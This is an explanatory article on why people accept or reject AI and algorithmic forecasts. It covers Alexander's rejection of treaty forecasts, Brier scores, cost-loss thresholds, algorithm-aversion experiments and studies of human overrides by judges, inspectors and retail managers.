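# When people disagree with an AI forecaster: trust, override and unwelcome predictions

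## What does it mean to reject a forecast?

An AI forecaster is a program, usually a large language model combined with other software, that estimates how likely a future event is. A user types in a question, and the program searches for evidence and produces a forecast, which is a probability or predicted value for something not yet known. Older statistical systems do similar work for storms and floods. All these systems only provide advice to the person or organization making the decision, who may find the forecast implausible or simply unwelcome. Whether the forecast is true and what to do about it are separate questions.

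In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with human superforecasters (people who have shown exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments). He was pessimistic about whether the public would listen, because people already carry chatbots that could correct many of their false opinions and don't ask them. He repeated his judgement about AI forecasters' accuracy that August in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*.

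Alexander tried two of the systems, from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen, by asking whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system ran for five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost him $8 and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster told him 5–10%, and he was impressed.

Then Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system estimated the probability at 1%, and Preseen's estimated it at 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that had recently put its money and energy into bringing about this treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but he then set the forecasts aside and remained hopeful.

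One reason he gave was that AI forecasters have a good record on questions like who will win an election or whether two countries will go to war within a year, but there is much less evidence about how they do on long-term, society-wide or truly weird events. He counted the treaty among these. He also claimed that AI experts, including people from his own movement, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had.

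Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, which has a forecasting system to sell, gives the first reason some support. He said in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that one of the best forecasters he has worked with expects to lose to the system on near-term, familiar questions, but to have a huge advantage over it in a world that AI has transformed. Schwarz thinks AI will eventually do well on those questions too, but concedes that this is hard to test. The same doubt applies to the 7% that Alexander was happy with, because the colds question also looked fourteen years ahead and depended on how a whole society would behave, though in that case a human had agreed with the forecast. Alexander's claim about the experts looks weaker. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten followed the link he gave for it and didn't find the claim there. The same reader asked whether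 the movement had ever given the treaty itself a higher probability.

Alexander called this a bad look. He had been complaining that other people would be too stubborn to trust the machines, yet he wrote, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." He had also partly resisted human forecasters before. In an earlier passage that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten, he recalls lowering his estimate of the danger from AI when superforecasters rated it low, but declines to lower it again each time they reach the same result.

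### How to score a probability

Alexander's doubt is about track records, which take some care to measure when forecasts are probabilities. A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If the treaty went through next year, a forecast of 1% would look foolish, but a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred events should expect about one of them to happen.

So the evidence has to come from many forecasts. One test is calibration. *Proper Scoring Rules* defines a forecast as calibrated when the events it gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. For example, it rains on about 70% of the days that got a 70% chance of rain.

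Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but would not have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

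Brier's score catches the difference. In the modern version, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Take the gap between the forecast and that number, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. (Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so it gives 0.08 instead of 0.04 in the first case and runs from 0 to 2.) Always saying 50% scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). In Brier's example, the constant 30% forecast scores 0.21 on the modern scale, and the actual forecasts score about 0.095 because they better distinguished wet occasions from dry ones.

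Because the errors are squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score, where lower is better, only by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes an event is 80% likely. If she says 80%, she expects a score of 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 one time in five, an average of 0.16. If she says 100%, she expects 0 four times in five and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 0.20. Saying 60% also gives an average of 0.20.

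*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.095 for the best language model working alone on 4,974 questions, and 0.076 for a calibrated forecast from an outside source on the same questions. Brier scores can compare forecasters only on the same questions, because a score depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to zero by predicting sunrises. The model's 0.095 therefore doesn't show that it forecasts as well as the Weather Bureau, which had the same score on ten occasions of possible rain. Similarly, a good score on elections is at best indirect evidence of how well a forecaster can predict treaties.

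### When a forecast is worth acting on

To decide how to act on a probability, people also need to know what is at stake. Suppose a town official must decide tonight whether to evacuate a district beside a river. Evacuating costs 1 million whether or not the river floods. Staying costs nothing if it doesn't flood and 10 million if it does, a loss that evacuating would avoid entirely.

| | Flood | No flood |
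|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 million (hit) | 1 million (false alarm) |
| Stay | 10 million (miss) | 0 (correct rejection) |

The labels are standard in the study of warnings. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses the same cost-to-loss ratio of one to ten and describes it as typical for people who use weather warnings.

If the chance of a flood is p, staying costs p × 10 million on average, and evacuating costs 1 million for certain. The two costs are equal when p is 10%, which is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is worth its cost. In a case this simple, the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting avoids.

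Suppose an advisory system puts the chance of a flood at 20%. Staying would then cost 2 million on average, so the system recommends evacuation. The official believes the chance is 5%, which makes the average cost of staying half a million, and he wants to leave people in their homes. If he does, he makes a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, which is called an override. If he instead lowered the 20% to 12% before using it, that would be an adjustment. It would not change the decision here, since 12% is still above the threshold.

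Even if a forecast 20% chance of flooding is correct, four out of five evacuations ordered on such forecasts will turn out to have been unnecessary. An official who judges the system by whether the last flood came will conclude that it gives too many false alarms, even though the system is well calibrated.

### What the disagreement is about

The obvious reading of the dispute is that the official and the system disagree about how likely the river is to flood. The official may know something the system doesn't, such as that workmen raised the embankment last month, or he may just find 20% hard to believe. Either way, evidence about floods and about the system's record bears on the disagreement. It also helps to check whether the gap between their estimates changes the decision. Here it does, because the 10% threshold for evacuating lies between the official's 5% and the system's 20%. If the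 evacuation cost only 200,000, the threshold would be 2%, and both estimates would favour evacuating.

Alexander's dispute with the AI forecasters appears to be of this sort, since he thought the treaty was the kind of event they get wrong. But he gave no number of his own, so we can't tell how far his forecast was from theirs. Some people are pessimistic about an agreement too. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its compliance anyway.

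The official might instead accept the 20% and still refuse to evacuate. Perhaps he thinks the figure of 1 million leaves out too much, because frail residents can die in a hurried move and people who evacuate unnecessarily may not leave next time. If he puts the full cost at 3 million, his threshold is 30%, and a 20% chance of a flood falls short of it. He has overridden the recommendation without disputing the forecast, so showing him the system's excellent Brier score would not address his objection. Conversely, an official who believed his own 5% but put the loss at 30 million would have a threshold of about 3%. He would order the evacuation even though he thought the system's forecast was too high.

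People can also agree on every cost and differ in how much they fear a very bad outcome. Stephenson's paper gives an example in which a hazard strikes on one day in thirty on average, and a user decides each day for a month whether to take precautions. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the harmless days, while one who wants to keep the worst months from being ruinous should accept them on about 23%. By Stephenson's formula, the more cautious policy catches around three quarters of the hazards, and the other catches just under half. Both users have the same forecasting system and face the same costs, so I don't think either could fairly accuse the other of misreading the forecast.

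The treaty's supporters could reason the same way. Suppose they think a treaty would be worth a thousand times what their campaign costs. The campaign is then worth its cost if it raises the treaty's chances by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so a donor could fully accept the 1% forecast and keep donating. Alexander did not have to reject the forecast to keep supporting the cause.

As that calculation shows, the user may also care about a different question from the one the system answered. The 1% is the chance that a treaty happens, but a donor needs to know how much the campaign changes that chance, which neither system estimated. The flood dispute could have the same explanation. If the system's 20% is the chance that the river tops its bank at the gauge, and the official's 5% is the chance that water gets into the houses, both can be right.

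Whether someone rejects a forecast depends on how the question is worded. Alexander's human superforecaster gave a range for the colds question because it could mean halving the total number of colds or halving the number of people who catch one in a given year. The treaty question was narrow, requiring a treaty, a slowdown and cryptographic verification all at once. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US Treasury secretary said later that autumn that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though no written statement included this. Neither event would count as the treaty Alexander asked about. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare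 Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, but he expects a deadly AI accident to bring Trump and Xi into direct talks. Somebody with his views could accept the 1% forecast for the treaty and still work towards an emergency deal.

A subtler mismatch can arise when a forecast is meant to guide a choice. Alexander gives the example of Democrats asking which of two candidates, one of them a socialist, would be more likely to win the presidency if nominated. A forecaster might reason that the party would nominate the socialist only during an economic crisis, that voters in a crisis would turn against the party in power, and that she would therefore have an excellent chance of winning if nominated. That reasoning could be correct even if the other candidate were the better choice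 in any actual situation. The party wanted to know how its choice would affect the result, but the forecast also reflects the conditions that would lead the party to make that choice.

Suppose, finally, that the system's forecast and the official's own estimate refer to the same flood and assume the original costs, so that they differ only in the probability. If the system's 20% is right and he stays, he accepts an average loss of 2 million to save an evacuation costing 1 million, which wastes 1 million on average. If his own 5% is right and he evacuates, he spends 1 million to avoid an average loss of half a million, which wastes half a million. Wrongly rejecting the forecast therefore wastes twice as much as wrongly following it, so he should evacuate if he thinks the system has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. If evacuating cost 1.5 million instead, the proportions would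 reverse, and he would need to be two-thirds sure of the system before following it.

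## Why do people reject a machine's predictions?

How much the official at the river should trust the 20% forecast depends largely on the system's record. But in experiments, seeing a machine's record often makes people less willing to use the machine, even when its record is better than their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its name, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good or worse human advice.

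### Watching the machine make mistakes

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of the class, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model, a formula fitted to the records of earlier students, made predictions from the same details. In a practice stage covering 15 students, some participants made predictions and saw their own errors, some saw the model's errors, and some saw both. The rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, with $1 paid for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

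The model was more accurate than people were. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the experiments that used this task, and nearly twice as large in two others, which asked for the rank of US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both human and model errors, most of whom had seen the model do better. The evidence is slightly weaker when only people who had seen the model do better are counted, because chance could explain the difference in the smaller airline experiment. The difference held up when the researchers repeated that experiment with 1,036 people.

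Watching the model perform lowered people's confidence in it, but watching a human make mistakes did not have the same effect. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen nothing and 2.49 among those who had seen the model perform. People's confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

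People may reject a machine's predictions partly because they expect far too much accuracy. In the larger airline experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when its real rate was 6 in 50. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, when the real rate for humans was about 2. People who expect this much accuracy would probably have little patience with the false alarms that even a well-calibrated flood system gives.

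But people don't reject a model's predictions only because they doubt its accuracy. Some participants in the larger airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among these, 63% of those who hadn't watched it make predictions bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants in several of the experiments thought the model weighed information more consistently than they did, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes. In the business-school task, they also thought humans were better at detecting exceptions. Alexander's main reason for setting aside the treaty forecast was similar.

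### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to take the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

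The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people used the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% used the model's predictions when they couldn't change them. The share was 71% when they could move each prediction by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit moved predictions by only 1.33 percentiles on average. The groups that could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, because more of their members used the model. In an experiment on airline passengers, reported in an earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, permission to make changes raised the share using the model from 47% to at least 75%.

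Moving a prediction by two percentiles barely changes it, so people who accepted the model once they could do this can't have objected much to its predictions. They seem to have wanted some say in the result. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency first among the causes. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion and found that changing how people interact with the system worked best.

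### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. The measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes her answer to 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

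In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who thought an algorithm had produced the estimate gave the advice a weight of 45%, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 30%. Both descriptions were true, because the researchers had averaged many people's guesses to get the number. The preference was similar for forecasts of how songs would place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (38% against 26%). When people could choose their adviser, 39 out of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant.

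Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment and offered a bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's advice, but people gave it about 11 points less.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model too. People turned against it after seeing its errors, and Logg and colleagues' participants saw no errors. Logg and colleagues' participants were also comparing an algorithm with other people, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' were comparing it with themselves. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Dietvorst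 and colleagues' participants also seemed readier to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. So some of what looks like distrust of machines is people's confidence in their own judgement, which would also lead them to discount a human's advice.

This confidence may be strongest where forecasts matter most. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who regularly make forecasts. These professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

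### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often want a human doctor even if an AI is more accurate, because they feel their circumstances are unique. People readily turn to AI, however, for forecasts of stock trends.

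Qin and colleagues measured preferences with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans when either failed (d = −0.50). These differences are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random person judging an AI will give a higher rating than a random person judging a human about 58% of the time.

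The supplement to Qin and colleagues' paper breaks the results down further. These figures exclude eight extreme results, and the last column gives the range that should contain the effect in four out of five new studies.

| Does AI seem more capable than humans? | Does the task seem to need personal treatment? | Average d | Range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
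| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four ranges include zero, so the theory predicts averages much better than it predicts any one case. It fits the founding experiments fairly well. Predicting airline traffic needs no personal treatment, and seeing a model's errors makes it seem less capable, which should turn a preference for the machine into a preference for humans. The 63% and 55% figures are harder to explain this way, because those people still thought the model more likely to be perfect. The dating experiment is also hard to explain. Romance seems to need personal treatment, yet people gave the algorithm's advice more weight, perhaps because the date was somebody else's.

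Floods and treaties don't call for personal treatment either, so the theory implies that people will accept or reject forecasts about them mostly based on how capable they think the system is.

That opinion may be improving. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a second meta-analysis, combines 440 results from 76,142 people on consumers' reactions to AI over two decades. It finds a mild average aversion (d = −0.21), which shrinks to almost nothing in the most recent years. The change is clearest in judgements of AI's performance and competence. Aversion is also weaker in studies that resemble real life more closely, which suggests that artificial experiments have exaggerated it.

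The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when it had a physical body, while the consumer analysis found that people reacted most negatively to robots. This conflict matters little for forecasting software, but it is a reason not to treat either average as a fixed fact about human nature. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, though many others did not.

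### Disliking the message

Most of these experiments study distrust of the source by comparing advice from a machine with advice from a person, and the content of the advice is neutral. But someone could trust a system in general and still reject a particular prediction because of what it implies. To test this, researchers have to keep the source the same and change the message.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues came close to doing this in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (December 2025). They showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and surgery, some true and some containing lies. Each account came with a judgement that participants believed was from an AI lie detector. The detector was fictitious, and the researchers had set it to be right either 54% or 89% of the time. Its judgement was a position on a scale, converted to run from 0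 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Participants then marked their own judgement on the same scale.

People resisted the machine's accusations of lying far more than its judgements of truth. On average, they moved its score towards truth by 19 points when it judged an account to be a lie, but towards lying by only 5 when it judged an account to be true. They moved further from an accusation when the machine was more confident in it. People using the 89% detector would have done better by accepting its judgements.

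The finding about confidence could arise even if people ignored the machine. Someone who thinks an account is probably true and rates it at 60 is 20 points away from a mild accusation at 40 and 55 points away from a confident one at 5, so she will seem to reject the confident accusation more strongly. The extra resistance to accusations could have a similar explanation. People generally assume that others are honest, and someone who believes that lies are rare has a reason to doubt any accusation, whoever makes it.

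People may doubt a machine's accusation because they assume others are honest, or they may believe it but hesitate to act on it because of the social consequences of calling somebody a liar. Loconte and colleagues discuss both explanations, but the experiment can't separate them. Overconfidence also played a part, as people who thought they were better than the machine at spotting lies tended to depart further from its predictions. People aren't always reluctant to accuse, however. Loconte and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024) in which people who had chosen to see a lie detector's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than people who saw them without asking.

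Motivated reasoning is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The lie-detection experiment is only indirect evidence of it, because participants had no personal reason to want a stranger's story to be true. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants may have had more of a motive, since they resisted the model more when it would replace their own forecasts and may have disliked being replaced. However, overconfidence alone would produce the same result.

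A good test of motivated reasoning would give people who care about an outcome both welcome and unwelcome forecasts from the same system, on equally familiar and equally hard questions. Alexander accidentally ran a version of this test when he accepted the forecast about colds and rejected the one about the treaty. But the treaty was also the stranger event, and only the colds forecast had a human superforecaster's support. His reaction could reflect motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect an honest belief that the system was bad at unusual questions.

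### Accepting bad advice

People also make the opposite error, called automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. Logg and colleagues' results show how this could happen, because their participants relied more on advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, despite having almost no information about how the algorithm worked. The advice about the man's weight was excellent, so following it helped them, but they might also have followed bad advice with the same label. Logg and colleagues also describe research by Dijkstra, whose participants favoured a computer system's arguments over a human's and still did after seeing the system make mistakes.

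The lie-detection experiment can show how much a poor machine influences people, because half of its participants had one that was right only 54% of the time. The analysis included only people who could correctly recall their machine's accuracy afterwards, so they had evidently taken in that figure. On average, the machine rated accounts at about 25 when it judged them to be lies and about 75 when it judged them to be true. Given how far people moved from those ratings, they must have rated the same accounts at about 47 and 67, so the machine's judgement made a difference of about 20 points. Their own reading of the accounts can explain very little of that gap, because the machine's judgements were barely related to the truth.

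If the scale is read as a probability, a 20-point difference is too large for the machine that was right 54% of the time. Its judgement should move someone with no other evidence to 54% or 46%, a difference of 8 points. For the machine that was right 89% of the time, the difference should have been 78 points, but it was about 30. On this rough calculation, people listened more to the better machine, but they relied on it less than half as much as they should have, and they relied on the worse one more than twice as much as they should have.

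The experiment doesn't show that the bad machine made anyone worse at spotting lies, because no group worked without a machine for comparison. People are also so poor at detecting lies unaided that their accuracy could not have fallen much.

### What low stakes leave out

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. They could earn at most $10 for accuracy in the 2015 experiments, and in the lie-detection experiment everyone received £1.80 however well they did. Nobody had to explain a decision to a superior or to the people it affected.

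People are probably more reluctant to rely on AI when the stakes are higher. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes another meta-analysis, in which people rated human and AI advice about equally when they were only evaluating it. When they had to decide whether to follow it, they preferred human advice, though less so when the decision felt remote from their own lives. Qin and colleagues likewise found that the preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. An official who admires a forecasting system in a demonstration might therefore still hesitate to evacuate a district based on its forecast.

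Realistic consumer studies find weaker aversion, which seems to suggest the opposite, but their stakes may still be low because participants may only be choosing a product. Neither finding shows how people behave when they will be blamed if the machine is wrong.

The experimenters could also be sure that rejecting the model was a mistake, while outsiders to a real decision usually can't. They knew the outcomes, had built or chosen the model, and in the 2015 experiments had given participants the same facts as the model. The official at the river may know relevant facts that the system lacks. If he stays put because of them, he may be right, even though he may look just like a participant who gave up a bonus by rejecting the model.

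## Do people do better when they override the system?

Organizations let doctors, judges and flood officials overrule their systems partly because these people may have information the system lacks. Long before AI forecasters existed, psychologists were asking whether experts use this freedom well.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of predictions about people that compared clinical prediction, in which an expert judges each case, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines recorded facts about the case in the same way every time. The formulas were far simpler than today's systems, but they generally did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled later comparisons from medicine and psychology. Formulas were more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies.

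### The broken leg

Meehl thought an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's habits to predict whether he will go to the cinema on a Friday night. Someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is private information, a relevant fact that the person has and the system lacks. It is also easy to verify, and it almost always keeps people at home.

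Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker than that. Suppose the professor goes to the cinema on 90 Fridays out of 100, and the formula always predicts that he will go, so it makes 10 mistakes. An observer who overrules it on two Fridays when he has a broken leg cuts the mistakes to 8. But if she also overrules it on ten Fridays when he looks tired, and he goes anyway on nine of them, she corrects one more mistake and adds nine new ones, for a total of 16.

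The professor starts out nine times as likely to go as to stay at home. A clue therefore justifies predicting that he will stay only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays as on Fridays when he goes. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but looking tired probably doesn't.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a similar choice for judges. A system predicts from recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and criminal history. A judge can use those facts too, along with unrecorded ones, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. But irrelevant or barely relevant things, such as tiredness or the defendant's manner, add noise to the judge's prediction. Overriding the system makes predictions more accurate only if the unrecorded facts improve them more than the noise worsens them.

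### Bail judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the case is over. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied these decisions in a city that gave its judges an algorithm's advice. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, generally a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention.

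*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the research, describes decisions made from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw the score and the facts behind it, such as past convictions and age at first arrest. They also saw information the algorithm did not use, including details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. They overrode the algorithm for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining.

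A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may believe the score but have a higher threshold for detention, like the official who accepts a 20% forecast but won't evacuate. Because she releases riskier people, she will see more misconduct than a stricter judge, even if she predicts their behaviour well.

To separate accuracy from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 20 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 25%. The algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If 18 of those would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate is 22.5%, and the judge did 2.5 percentage points worse.

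The real gap averaged 2.4 points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Most judges' overrides were no better than rejecting recommendations at random.

The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe whether they would have missed court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it affects many studies of overrides because the decisions being studied determine which outcomes researchers can see. If the judge detained people because she noticed a real danger that the score missed, assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same score hides her skill and makes the algorithm look better than it is.

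Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods to deal with this, using cases that are assigned to decision-makers almost at random. This can happen when courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty. If a lenient judge and a strict judge receive similar defendants, the outcomes of the lenient judge's cases suggest how the people detained by the strict judge would have behaved if released. The problem remains for defendants so risky that hardly any judge releases them.

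The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to NBER, they had similar politics to their colleagues and about as many years of experience. The less accurate judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement and, in a survey, appeared to give more weight to demographic factors, including race. The better judges paid more attention to relevant factors the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

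The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges' release rate barely moved. The felony had no bearing on the other defendants' cases, so the drop is a clear example of noise.

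With enough judges, a few would beat any algorithm by luck, and Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on how the best judges differ only suggestive. But luck alone would not explain why the decisions of judges who predicted better also changed less after a vivid case.

Such tools are quite inaccurate, which makes it more surprising that so many judges did worse than the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. It measured how often a tool would give a higher risk score to a random defendant who went on to commit misconduct than to a random defendant who didn't. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the tools did it 64% to 73% of the time. Judges with useful private information should have had plenty of room to improve on that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found limited evidence on when judges' overrides help, so any conclusion depends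 heavily on the study of this one city.

### Restaurants, clothes and car parts

Restaurant inspectors did no better than the judges. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, evaluated a trial in a large American city in early 2016. The inspectors had time for only about 40% of the restaurants they were supposed to visit, so their choices mattered. They ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. One algorithm ranked the same restaurants by their average number of past violations, and another applied machine learning to past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled the top choices from all three rankings into one list and asked the inspectors to work through it.

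The city gave one point for a minor violation, two for a critical one and five for a risk of food-borne illness. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, while the algorithms' choices averaged about 5 points more. The simple average of past violations did about as well as the machine-learning system, though the trial was too small to rule out a large difference between them. The inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, so the city lost much of the improvement.

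The inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about which kinds of restaurant commit violations. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether their choices saved travel time or reached restaurants that were overdue for a visit, and found little sign of these benefits. Algorithm aversion is also an unlikely explanation, since the city hadn't made it clear that an algorithm had picked the extra restaurants.

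Selective labels are a problem here too, because the inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. If they happened to pick the dirtiest of the algorithms' choices, the algorithms would look too good. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that this could explain the whole gap. The city had also asked inspectors where they intended to go, not where they expected the most violations, so some of their rankings may have reflected convenience more than bad prediction.

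An experiment can avoid the selective-labels problem by blocking overrides at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer that employed three of the four researchers. Zalando's algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialize in a category such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower the price. They may notice a change in fashion before it shows up in the algorithm's data. But they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

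The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only the less promising half of the managers' overrides, judged by comparing the company software's predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price. For 15 days, the researchers blocked the overrides on a random selection of these products. This raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but increased profit by an estimated 237%.

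The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered around 650,000 products, and blocked both good and bad overrides. Among products whose prices the managers had tried to change, revenue fell by 38%, with no clear effect on profit. Huelden and colleagues then split the overrides in half by how promising they looked. Blocking the more promising half reduced profit, so the managers evidently knew something useful. Blocking the less promising half seemed to increase profit again, though this time the increase could have been chance.

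Two weeks may be too short to judge these overrides. Managers sometimes cut prices because they expect to be left with too much stock, and clothes that don't sell at the algorithm's price might need a bigger discount later. If so, the experiments overstate the benefit of blocking the managers.

At a car-parts retailer, managers rejected a model's recommendations far more often. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for only about 25,000, so the model recommends which ones to stock. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an FM Magazine article by researchers who studied the company, reports that managers overrode 48% of the recommendations in one product category. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, so roughly four in five overrides were likely mistakes. It is hard to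 be certain, because a part that a store doesn't stock has no chance to sell there.

The same managers improved on the model when it had little history to learn from, as with new products, and when demand was volatile. They were only slightly more likely to override it in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for one that had been on sale for five years. They also overrode the model in many other cases.

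### Advising students

Georgia State University offers better evidence for human discretion. Software there warns advisers about students who are at risk of doing badly, and the advisers decide how to help. The university took part in a randomized trial that combined these warnings with intensive advising. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher than other students, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. None of the other ten institutions in the trial had significant gains, so the results must depend a good deal on how a college runs the programme.

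In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that the advisers were using private information. They give the example of a student who could not walk long distances because of a medical condition. The adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student earned high grades. Ordinary student records would not have suggested this.

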